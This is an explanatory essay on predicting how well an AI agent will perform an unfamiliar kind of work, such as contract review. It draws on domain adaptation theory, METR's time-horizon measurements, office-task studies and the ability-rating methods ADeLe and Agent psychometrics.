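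Two agents could have identical logs, with the same 180 successes in 200 results, even if one were excellent at contracts and the other useless. The firm could not use the logs to tell which was which.

The manager might try to make d smaller by considering only simple rules that treat every document alike, but then λ is likely to grow. An agent entering an invoice should copy "payment within 60 days" into the ledger without comment. An agent reviewing a contract should flag the same words if the firm's standard term is 30 days. A rule that treats both jobs alike will get one of them wrong. When λ is large, no rule in the set does well on both kinds of work. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) explains that a rule with few errors on the source is then not guaranteed to do well on the target. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that even a divergence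 of zero may not be enough.

Unlike d, λ can't be estimated without right answers for contracts, which the firm is trying to avoid paying for. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small when transfer is worth attempting. In language tasks, for instance, parts of speech and positive or negative sentiment are largely stable from one kind of document to another. Assuming that λ is small is weaker than the assumption behind reweighting, since the right answers may follow different rules in the two domains as long as some rule in H does well on both, but the firm still can't confirm it for contracts by keeping better records.

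The bound's logic is useful here, but the firm shouldn't try to get a number from it. An agent that reads files and takes many steps is far more complicated than a rule for sorting cases into two classes. The full theorem also has a term for sampling error, and with 200 examples of each kind of work that term is above 1 even for a very simple set of rules, so the bound can't rule out any error rate. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on error. An agent may do well on contracts even when the bound is consistent with total failure, and many systems do perform well on data that differ from their training data.

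Old data can also still be useful once a few new results arrive. Ben-David and colleagues tested ways of combining plentiful source data with scarce target data in sentiment classification. A suitable weighting did better than using either kind alone or weighting every example equally. Their analysis implies that the source data should get less weight as d and λ grow, much as the firm's log counts for less as the spread between its types grows.

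Without such new results, the manager can use the log for contracts only by assuming that any weakness that would spoil a contract review would also have shown up in the old tasks, about as often. The lawyer's example of a definition on page 3 that changes a clause on page 40 challenges this assumption. If no invoice, meeting or bug fix required the agent to connect two distant passages, the log contains no evidence that it can. To defend the assumption, the manager would have to describe contracts and the old tasks in the same terms, such as how long each takes a skilled person or which abilities it requires, and show that those terms predict where the agent fails.

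## Human working time as a measure of difficulty

Suppose the lawyer tells the manager that a contract review takes 30 minutes. If an agent's success depended mainly on how long a task takes a skilled person, the manager could expect the agent to do about as well on contracts as it does on other 30-minute tasks. METR based its best-known measure of AI progress on this idea, using mostly software tasks, and researchers have since tried it on other kinds of work.

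### One scale for agents and tasks

The Rasch model puts agents and tasks on one scale, so that the chance of success depends only on the gap between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) fitted this model to eleven agents on 250 tasks. In each task, the agent had four attempts to find and repair security flaws that the researchers had planted in real software. On the task of median difficulty, the model predicts a 77% chance of success for the four strongest agents, 61% for the next two and 42% for the other five.

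The Rasch model assumes that the difference between two agents' log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the same on every task, so no task can be easy for a weak agent and hard for a strong one. If the strongest group's chance of success fell to 50% on a harder task, the other groups' chances would be about 32% and 18%.

Real agents don't fully follow this rule. Claude Opus 5.5 came first overall in *CWE-bench* and GPT-6 Astra came fourth, yet Astra led in three of the ten classes of security flaw and solved 17 tasks that Opus 5.5 failed on all four attempts. Chance explains some of this. The four leading agents were within three percentage points of one another, and an agent with a 16% chance of solving a task will fail four times in a row about half the time.

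Even if the model fitted perfectly, the manager couldn't use it to place contracts on the scale. The model estimates a task's difficulty from the results of agents that have tried it, and she has no such results for contracts. She needs a measure of difficulty that is available before any agent has tried the task.

### From minutes to a chance of success

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with the group's current measurements, uses human working time for this purpose. The difficulty of a task is the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs for it, and the Rasch formula becomes

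p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the working time a skilled human needs for the task, and h is the agent's time horizon, the value of t at which it succeeds half the time. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of t divides the odds of success by e^β, which is about 1.8 when β is 0.6.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks in the current set, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits the formula by finding the values of h and β that make the agent's successes and failures most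 probable. METR gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar problems so that these families don't dominate the result.

Suppose the firm's agent has a horizon of 320 minutes and a slope of 0.6. A 30-minute task is 3.4 doublings shorter than the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 3.4, or about 2, and the chance of success is about 89%. If the agent's horizon for legal work were 50 times shorter, at 6.4 minutes, the same task would be 2.2 doublings longer than the horizon and the chance of success would be about 21%. Knowing that a contract takes 30 minutes therefore helps the manager only if she also knows which horizon applies to contracts.

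Estimates of time horizons are also imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the lower limit implies a 75% chance of success on a 30-minute software task, and the upper limit implies a 96% chance.

The formula also assumes that every doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting a flexible curve to METR's results for 26 models and checking its predictions on families of tasks they had left out. The curve predicted better than the formula's straight line on all 12 of their measures. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 3-minute one, but a 5-hour task was much more difficult than a 30-minute one.

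The correction barely changes the estimates for the strongest models, because most of the improvement came from older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. But much office work takes an amount of time that falls in the flat range. If that flat range also existed for office tasks, a manager who knew that an invoice takes 5 minutes and a spreadsheet 25 would still have little idea which is harder for an agent.

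### Other domains in 2025

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the formula to nine existing benchmarks, from science questions and contest mathematics to computer use and video. METR ran almost no new tests. Where a benchmark had published results for individual tasks, or for groups of easy and hard ones, METR fitted both the horizon and the slope. Where a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon at which the formula's average prediction matched that score.

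Many of the human times were rough estimates. For programming problems, one of the researchers used the times he remembered from practising for job interviews (8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard). For the computer-use benchmark OSWorld, METR used the length of recorded demonstrations and adjusted it for the 28% of tasks that people failed.

Horizons for science questions, mathematics and programming were between about 50 and 200 minutes. Those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. Inaccurate mouse clicks may be one reason, since OSWorld's developers found them in more than 75% of the failures they examined. But they may not explain the similar results on WebArena, where agents could read the underlying code of web pages instead of looking at a screen.

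The size of this gap depends on the assumed slope. METR had no task-level results for OSWorld, so it couldn't check whether tasks that took people longer were harder for agents. When it tried the same shortcut on its own tasks, the horizons were within a factor of two of the full method's, and usually within 25%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the true slope was much steeper than 0.6, and the shortcut overstated how fast horizons were growing.

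Video length was a poor guide to the difficulty of questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. To check whether the longer videos were mostly irrelevant footage, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much footage each answer requires. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by less than one percentage point, an effect statistically indistinguishable from zero.

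METR suggests that a longer video doesn't require more steps of reasoning. A person can also skip through a video, so its length isn't the same as the time needed to answer. The result is therefore evidence against measuring difficulty by the length of the material. A 60-page contract, for example, isn't necessarily harder for an agent than a 10-page one. The result is weaker evidence about human working time.

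Price was no better a predictor on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs. The success of OpenAI's o1 was not significantly related to a job's price, although one would expect price to reflect the hours a job takes. METR found this surprising because the jobs seemed similar to other software tasks, and in January 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that he still didn't know the reason. The manager therefore shouldn't use the lawyer's fee as a substitute for measuring how long she takes.

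### Newer results from desktops and offices

Newer agents have outperformed those in the 2025 figures for computer use. According to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026), the best agents exceeded 85% on the current version of OSWorld by July 2026, while people had scored 72.36% on the original. But the median OSWorld task takes a person only about two minutes.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, has 108 longer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from receipts and bank records spread across several applications. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. Agents completed fewer of the tasks that take people longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks that take people under 45 minutes. No model finished more than 10% of tasks that take about two and a half hours, and none finished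 any of the longest tasks.

These scores allow a rough estimate of horizons for desktop work. With a slope of 0.6, a score of 85% on two-minute tasks implies a horizon of about 15 minutes, and 22% on tasks of about 30 minutes implies a horizon of about 7 minutes. METR's estimate for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, on software tasks was 20 to 40 times longer than these. The gap between domains seems to have persisted through a year of fast progress, though its size is uncertain. *OSWorld 2.0* was designed to include difficulties that earlier benchmarks had neglected, and an agent that gets most of a task right still fails it. The best agent's average partial score was 54.8%.

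Human time also did little to predict which of the shorter tasks agents could do. Of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard, judging by average partial scores. One task involved closing a pop-up that drifts across the screen, which a person does without thinking. The agent works out where to click from a still image, and by then the pop-up has moved. Few of the benchmark's tasks take people less than 30 minutes, since about 70% take them more than an hour.

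The broadest evidence on office work comes from Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They wrote prompts for more than 6,000 tasks from the United States government's database of occupations and gave them to 41 language models. People with experience in each job estimated how long the tasks take and judged that a manager would accept 60% of the models' answers without edits.

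Success hardly depended on task length. A task ten times as long had log-odds of success only 0.27 lower, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to about 53%. When Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's original data in the same way, the drop was 1.08, four times as large. The 0.27 drop is equivalent to a slope of about 0.08 per doubling of task length. In its 2025 study, METR considered a time horizon meaningless for a benchmark if most models had slopes below 0.25. By that standard, a time horizon would be meaningless for most office work.

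The slope also varied by field. Four of the 22 fields are close to the firm's work:

| Field | Acceptable answers | Average human time | Change in log-odds for a tenfold longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 (not distinguishable from 0) |

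Legal work had the lowest success rate of any field. Its tasks were about three times as long as those in office support, but at the overall slope, this difference in length would explain only about 3 of the 14 percentage points between their success rates. The slope for legal work alone is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.5, because it is based on 600 judgements.

Length may matter more for agents than this result suggests. The models wrote a single answer of up to 700 words, with all the information in the prompt, so mistakes could not build up over a long series of actions. Errors in the estimated times would also flatten the slope. Mertens and colleagues calculated that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR, which they find implausible. They think the kind of task is a more likely explanation, since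 METR's tasks have fairly definite right answers and theirs often don't.

Human working time also predicts difficulty on some tasks outside METR's tests. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), three experts estimated how long 753 coding and web-research tasks would take to solve, and their estimates agreed well. For all four sizes of agent, success fell steadily as the estimated time increased. In both programming and web research that involves many searches, longer tasks usually have more steps that depend on one another.

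### What stays unpredictable within software

Even in software, when a model has a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length, its chances usually vary from task to task. METR found that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across models. If human time captured everything that matters about a task, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Most outcomes therefore depend on something about the tasks that working time doesn't measure.

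*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that a time-horizon curve can't show whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant or declines during a task. The researcher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that success falls with task length because an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. Later analyses found that the risk seems to decline as a task goes on. But if some tasks are much riskier per minute than others, the risky ones account for most of the early failures, and the average risk appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. Telling these possibilities apart requires repeated runs of the same task.

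METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people who set the human times had no background knowledge of the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, but a colleague who knows the project might need far less time. In its original study, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

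Epoch AI argued in 2025 that people still write their own emails, though most take well under an hour, because AI agents lack the necessary context. An agent can write a fluent reply to a job offer, but it doesn't know whether the recipient wants the job. Contract review has the same problem if only the lawyer remembers the exceptions to her firm's standard terms. The review might take her 30 minutes, but that doesn't include the years she spent learning those exceptions.

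METR now warns that any time horizon above 16 hours is unreliable, because it has too few tasks that long. Nguyen and Fithian add that nobody knows whether the relation between time and difficulty stays linear beyond the longest existing tasks, which take about 30 hours.

The measure is weakest at the reliability a firm would usually want. For an agent with a 320-minute horizon and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives these lengths:

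| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 320 minutes |
| 80% | 64 minutes |
| 90% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | 11 minutes |
| 99% | 1.6 minutes |

The last rows depend heavily on the shape of the curve, which METR fits mainly to tasks where success is far from certain. If the agent instead had a constant risk of failure per minute, as in Ord's model, the same 320-minute horizon would give a 99% horizon of 4.6 minutes.

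Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths to measure a 99% horizon directly. A perfect score on 300 tasks would put the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, while a perfect score on 30 would only put it below about 10%. The tasks must be diverse because 300 similar ones might not include the kind the agent fails. If 2% of the tasks were impossible to pass, every agent's 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

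### METR's replies to its critics

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, pointed out that METR's original set had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving. METR had published the topics of these tasks, many of them cybersecurity contests and machine learning, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on those topics. The post also questioned the curve used to estimate horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks that took one to two hours but on none that took two to four, which lowered its estimated horizon to 59 minutes.

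A METR researcher replied in the comments that the growth in horizons doesn't depend on the curve, and showed that a different curve gave a similar trend. Kwa agreed that the small number of tasks was a serious limitation. In January 2026 he wrote that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, and that METR most wanted to establish the rate of growth and where it would lead by 2030, not the horizon of any one model. METR has since enlarged its set of tasks.

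These replies are a reasonable defence of the trend, because an error that doubles every horizon leaves the rate of growth unchanged. But the firm wants to know how well one agent will do one kind of work, and a factor of two matters there. METR doesn't claim that its measure can be used to predict that. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

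Another commenter on the post raised a more basic objection, using the example of a pocket calculator. Multiplying two long numbers takes a person much longer than multiplying two short ones, but the calculator does both equally well until the result no longer fits on its display. Human time can predict a machine's failures only if what slows people down also makes the machine more likely to fail. METR addresses this by checking whether that holds in each domain, and it rejected video length and price on that basis.

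### A separate calibration for contracts

The firm can run the same check on its own log. Suppose skilled staff take the times in the table below. The last column shows the horizon that would produce the agent's success rate on each type of task, assuming a slope of 0.6.

| Task type | Human time | Success rate | Implied horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 5 minutes | 97.5% | 5.7 hours |
| Meetings | 10 minutes | 95% | 5.0 hours |
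| Spreadsheets | 30 minutes | 75% | 1.8 hours |
| Unit tests | 40 minutes | 90% | 8.4 hours |
| Small bugs | 60 minutes | 92.5% | 18 hours |

The longest horizon is ten times the shortest. If human working time measured difficulty on the same scale for all this work, the horizons would be about equal, apart from chance. For a 30-minute contract review, the predicted chance of success is 75% based on the spreadsheet horizon and 96% based on the bug-fix horizon. The true chance could be much lower than either if legal work differs from software work as much as desktop work seems to.

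To calibrate the scale for contracts, the firm would need both human times and agent results for contracts. It can't rely on published benchmarks for these, because only a few report human times at all, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents doing long tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) tries to avoid timing people by estimating task lengths from models' results, but that still requires models to have attempted the tasks.

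Human time becomes more useful once the firm has some results. If the agent handles 80% of 30-minute contracts acceptably and the slope is 0.6, its horizon for contracts would be about two and a half hours, and the manager could expect a success rate of about 69% on contracts that take the lawyer an hour. With the much flatter slope that Mertens and colleagues found for general office work, she could expect about 79%. The firm would need to calibrate on both short and long contracts, because she couldn't tell from results at a single length which slope is right.

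## Describing tasks by what they demand

Reconciling a spreadsheet and reviewing a contract may each take a skilled person 30 minutes, but the first requires attention and arithmetic, while the second requires legal knowledge and a sense of which clauses affect each other. If the manager could rate how much of each ability a task requires, and knew how much of each her agent had, she might be able to predict how well it would review contracts before it had tried one. Researchers have tried this with language models that answer questions and with agents that write code. The predictions are better than guessing even on unfamiliar work, but they become less accurate as the work becomes less familiar.

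### Sorting work by occupation or skill

The best-known descriptions of work come from governments. O*NET, the United States database of occupations, lists typical tasks for each occupation. ESCO, its European Union counterpart, links occupations to the skills and knowledge they require. In such a system, the firm's invoices and spreadsheets would count as bookkeeping, its unit tests and bug fixes as software development, and its meetings as office support. Contracts would count as legal work, a category that doesn't appear in the log.

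The manager would learn little about her agent from these labels. The two bookkeeping tasks have the highest and lowest success rates in the log, 97.5% and 75%. An occupation or skill label describes what the work is about and who normally does it, and the same label can cover both easy and hard tasks.

A model's scores can also vary widely across benchmarks that are said to test the same ability. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) compares four benchmarks that their creators present as tests of reasoning. A small version of Qwen trained on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Anyone who concluded from the GSM8K score alone that the model was "good at reasoning" would have expected it to do far better on OlymMATH Hard than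 it did.

O*NET also rates occupations on abilities such as written comprehension, which is closer to what the manager needs. But each rating covers a whole occupation, so the rating for lawyers is the same whether the task is a two-page confidentiality agreement or the purchase of a company.

A taxonomy by ability classifies tasks by the abilities they require, whatever their subject. Tolan and colleagues took tasks from worker surveys, occupational databases and AI benchmarks, and marked which of 14 general capabilities each task needs. A yes-or-no mark can't separate easy arithmetic from hard arithmetic, so Zhou and colleagues later replaced the marks with levels.

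Zhou and colleagues also compared their ability scales with two simpler taxonomies. As they describe them, Miller and Tang's taxonomy sorts requests to a language model into six categories, including summarising, reviewing work and retrieving information, and Bloom's taxonomy, from education, has six levels that run from knowledge to evaluation. The ability scales predicted models' success better than either taxonomy. This supports detailed descriptions over broad categories, but the comparison didn't test O*NET or ESCO. Eighteen ratings also carry more information than six categories or levels, so part of the advantage may come from the amount of detail rather than the choice of abilities.

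### Eighteen scales

The method, called ADeLe, starts with 18 rubrics. Each defines a scale from 0 (the task doesn't need this at all) to 5 or more, with a description and three example questions for every level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and recognising which information is relevant. Five cover areas of knowledge, one of which includes law and business. The other two measure how unusual a task is and its volume, both of which can make it harder without requiring a new ability. Volume is based on the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so this scale is close to METR's measure of difficulty.

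A further rating, which isn't a demand, records how hard it is to guess the right answer. For example, a multiple-choice question with four options gets 75%.

To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues used a rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10 can do a level 2 task, one in 100 a level 3 task, and so on. They didn't calibrate this on real populations. The method allows a model to be strong in knowledge and weak in attention, but within each scale it assumes that tasks fewer people can do are also harder for the model.

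Zhou and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which produced nearly 290,000 ratings. One of their examples is a classic psychological test in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble might need level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning. A task's ratings make up its demand profile.

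Five of the researchers checked GPT-4o's ratings on a sample of 50 questions per scale, with three people rating each question. Agreement among the people averaged 0.83 before they discussed their ratings, on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus they reached afterwards averaged 0.86. This shows that the people and the model applied the rubrics in much the same way. The raters all belonged to the research team, though, so a lawyer or an accountant might agree with GPT-4o less.

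The model being tested then answers all the questions, and its results give an ability profile. To measure knowledge of natural science, for instance, the method uses only questions where no other demand is rated higher. It plots the share of correct answers at each level of natural science demand and fits an S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, based on 3,785 questions.

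An ability of this kind depends less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Llama got 62% of those questions right. If someone had added hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions, its score would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. The profile also uses only one model's results, which suits the firm because it has no results from other agents. Methods that look for a general factor need results from many agents.

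### Matching a task to an agent

An earlier preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), illustrates the matching with four unnamed abilities. A system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system will probably fail because it has only 2 of the 4 demanded on the second ability, and its surplus on the other three doesn't make up for that.

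A similar approach can explain the real scores above. The small Qwen model had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming new concepts. A typical GSM8K question demands levels of 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, while OlymMATH Hard demands around 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but the model did slightly worse on GPQA because it also demands scientific knowledge.

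For the firm's agent, suppose that four scales matter and that its chance of meeting a demand of level d with an ability of level a is

1/(1 + e^(−1.5(a − d)))

The slope of 1.5 and all the levels in the table are invented.

| | Attention | Comprehension | Finding relevant information | Applied knowledge | Lowest single chance | All four multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's ability | 4.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 | | |
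| Invoices | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 98% | 96% |
| Spreadsheets | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 86% | 72% |
| Contracts | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 57% | 30% |

The last two columns combine the four scales in two simple ways. Taking the lowest chance of success assumes that only the hardest demand matters. Multiplying the four chances assumes that the demands cause failures independently. The resulting estimate is probably too low, because each curve comes from tasks with several demands and already includes some failures due to the others. The agent's real success rates on invoices and spreadsheets fall between the two estimates, but only because the levels were chosen to fit those rates.

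On contracts, the estimates are 27 points apart because two demands are close to the limit of what the agent can do. Raising its attention by one level would lift the lowest chance only from 57% to 61%, since finding relevant information would then be the weakest point. The estimate is also sensitive to the ratings. If the lawyer rates the demand for attention at 5 instead of 4, the lowest chance drops to 23%.

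Zhou and colleagues therefore made their main predictions with a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, rather than a fixed rule. For each model, they trained a separate forest on thousands of that model's results to turn a question's 19 ratings into a probability of success. The firm couldn't do the same with its log, because 20 failures are far too few to learn how 19 ratings combine to predict success.

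### Predictions for unseen tasks

The conclusions researchers can draw from a held-out test depend on what they keep out of the training data. If they keep out random questions, the predictor has still seen others from the same task, so the test is like predicting how the agent will do on its 41st invoice. Keeping out a whole task or benchmark is closer to the firm's problem with contracts.

Zhou and colleagues ran all three tests on 15 models. For comparison, they trained one predictor on word embeddings (lists of numbers representing the question's words) and fine-tuned a language model to predict success from the question's text. The scores are AUROCs averaged over the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

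| Kept out of training | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

The full figures come from the preprint, and the version published in *Nature* gives the same results for the demand ratings. On random questions, the ratings did no better than the fine-tuned model. Their advantage appeared on new tasks and grew on new benchmarks, which suggests that the other predictors had relied on wording that helped only on familiar benchmarks.

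The gap between 0.75 and 0.48 overstates the ratings' advantage, because the embeddings were simple averages over the words in each question. The fine-tuned language model is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.06 lower than the ratings. It also took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor for each model, while the random forest took four seconds on a laptop.

Some of the benchmarks treated as new were similar to others in the set. The 20 benchmarks came from only nine papers, and several test reasoning about time, so when the researchers held out one of these, the predictor could still learn from the others. The firm's log contains no task that is similar to contract review in this way.

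The ratings were well calibrated. The average gap between predicted and actual success was about 1 percentage point for random questions, 2 for new tasks and 4 for new benchmarks. That is encouraging for a manager who wants a success rate, but she would be relying on the prediction for just one benchmark, and an average over many can hide a large error on any one of them.

### Why accuracy falls on new benchmarks

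One of the two reasons Zhou and colleagues give for the fall from 0.84 to 0.75 is that 63 tasks don't cover enough combinations of demands. A chemistry benchmark, for example, may require a mix of knowledge and abilities that none of the others requires. They suggest that if the training data covered the combinations well, predictions for any new benchmark would be as good as those for random questions. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

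The other is a shortage of very hard questions. The strongest models still got many level 5 questions right, so their results don't show the limits of their abilities. The fall was indeed largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and include the strongest models in the study.

But the preprint's results for two models count against this second reason. The questions were about equally hard for Llama-3.1-405B, which isn't a reasoning model and got 68% right, and the small Qwen reasoning model, which got 70% right. Between new tasks and new benchmarks, Llama's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, while Qwen's fell from 0.81 to 0.69. An even smaller reasoning model, which got only 56% right and so provided plenty of failures to learn from, fell from 0.79 to 0.68.

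The ratings seem to leave out something that makes reasoning models fail on unfamiliar benchmarks. Developers now build most leading agents on reasoning models, so a firm can more realistically expect an AUROC of about 0.7 on a new benchmark than the average of 0.75.

### What an AUROC means for one contract

An AUROC of 0.75 means that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure three times out of four. It is not the share of tasks the predictor gets right or the chance that the next task succeeds.

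The manager could use such a predictor to decide which contract reviews the lawyer should reread. Suppose the agent reviews 100 contracts and gets 10 wrong, and the lawyer rereads the 20 that the predictor considers riskiest. If the predictor's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, she would find about this many of the failures:

| AUROC | Failures found in 20 rereadings | Failures missed in the other 80 |
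|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 2 | 8 |
| 0.70 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.84 | 6 or 7 | 3 or 4 |
| 0.91 | 8 | 2 |

At 0.75, the lawyer would find more than twice as many failures as by picking contracts at random. Whether she can tolerate the five failures she would still miss depends on how much harm a missed clause would do. To find nine of the ten, she would have to reread about 66 contracts, which would save her little time.

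The predictor might also do worse on contracts than these figures suggest. In the ADeLe tests, it could have gotten much of its score by telling easy benchmarks from hard ones. The firm's contracts may all have similar demand profiles, because they come from similar suppliers and the agent does the same task with each. If the profiles were identical, the predictor would give every contract the same chance of success. That could help the manager decide whether to give contracts to the agent, but not which of its reviews to reread.

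### From questions to agents

The models in these tests answered questions in text, without tools, so they weren't agents. The newest, the small Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, date from January 2025. Zhou and colleagues say others can extend the scales to agents, but the scales don't fully cover abilities such as navigation, and open-ended work may need better automatic grading.

Their choice of questions also favoured work that is easy to mark. They left out benchmarks that require long answers or allow several valid ones, then removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two language models didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. These choices tend to exclude work like contract review, where the answer is long and two lawyers may disagree about whether it is acceptable.

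*Agent psychometrics* applies a similar idea to agents, but only in software. It uses published results from SWE-bench Verified; the harder SWE-bench Pro; Terminal-Bench 2.0, where agents do tasks at a command line; and GSO, where they must speed up a program until it runs at least 95% as fast as an expert's version.

Two language models rate each task. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the problem description (the issue), the tests and the correct solution. It then rates qualities such as how much specialised knowledge the task requires, how unusual it is and how hard the cause of the fault would be to find. GPT-5.4 explores the project's code with 8 to 15 commands, without trying to solve the task, and rates features of the code such as its size. The main version of the method uses 15 ratings in all.

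The researchers first fit the Rasch model to known results. They then find the weights w and the constant b that best predict a task's difficulty β from its ratings f:

β ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₅f₁₅ + b

They calculate a new task's difficulty from its ratings, so no agent has to attempt the task first, and then put that difficulty into the Rasch formula with the agent's known ability.

With both ratings and embeddings, AUROC on new tasks from a familiar benchmark was between 0.76 and 0.84. These figures aren't comparable with ADeLe's, because Zhou and colleagues trained and scored a separate predictor for each model, whereas *Agent psychometrics* pools many agents. Part of the pooled score comes from distinguishing strong agents from weak ones, which doesn't help a firm with one agent. A baseline that used only each agent's average success rate scored between 0.66 and 0.73.

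### Information from the future

Some of the ratings depend on information a firm wouldn't have when deciding whether to hand over a task. The correct solution exists only after someone has solved the task, and in the SWE-bench benchmarks, the tests also come from the developers' own fix. Only the issue and the existing code are available beforehand.

*Agent psychometrics* reports how AUROC on new tasks changes as the language models receive more of this information. These results use the ratings without embeddings.

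| Information available | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' average success only | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Issue | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Issue and code | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| Issue, code and tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Issue, code, tests and solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |
| Ceiling | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

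The ceiling is the score of a Rasch model fitted to the same results it was predicting. With only the issue and the code, the ratings improve on the average success rate by 0.06 to 0.08 on three of the benchmarks. On GSO they don't improve on it, and most of the gain comes from adding the solution. That makes sense if the difficulty of speeding up a program lies mainly in finding the right change, which the request for a faster program doesn't reveal.

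On Terminal-Bench, the issue alone does almost as well as all the information together. But the rating model also received each task's difficulty label (easy, medium or hard), so part of that score may reflect a human judgement of difficulty.

The tests helped most on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers can't say whether the tests reveal how hard a problem is or make it harder. Both are possible, since OpenAI's audit found tests in that benchmark that rejected correct solutions. A predictor that reads the tests may partly be predicting which correct solutions they will reject.

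Before the agent reviews a new contract, the firm would have the contract, its own standard terms and the instructions to the agent. The lawyer could also write down in advance what makes a review acceptable, which would serve the same purpose as the tests. But the firm wouldn't have a finished review yet. If the firm tested a predictor on old contracts and gave it the lawyer's reviews of them, the results would be better than the firm could get on new contracts.

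### New benchmarks and new agents

To test predictions for a wholly new benchmark, the researchers trained the method on three benchmarks and applied it to the fourth.

| Method | SWE-bench Pro | GSO |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average success only | 0.571 | 0.637 |
| Embeddings | 0.667 | 0.724 |
| Ratings | 0.696 | 0.743 |
| Ratings and embeddings | 0.674 | 0.719 |
| Ceiling | 0.913 | 0.912 |

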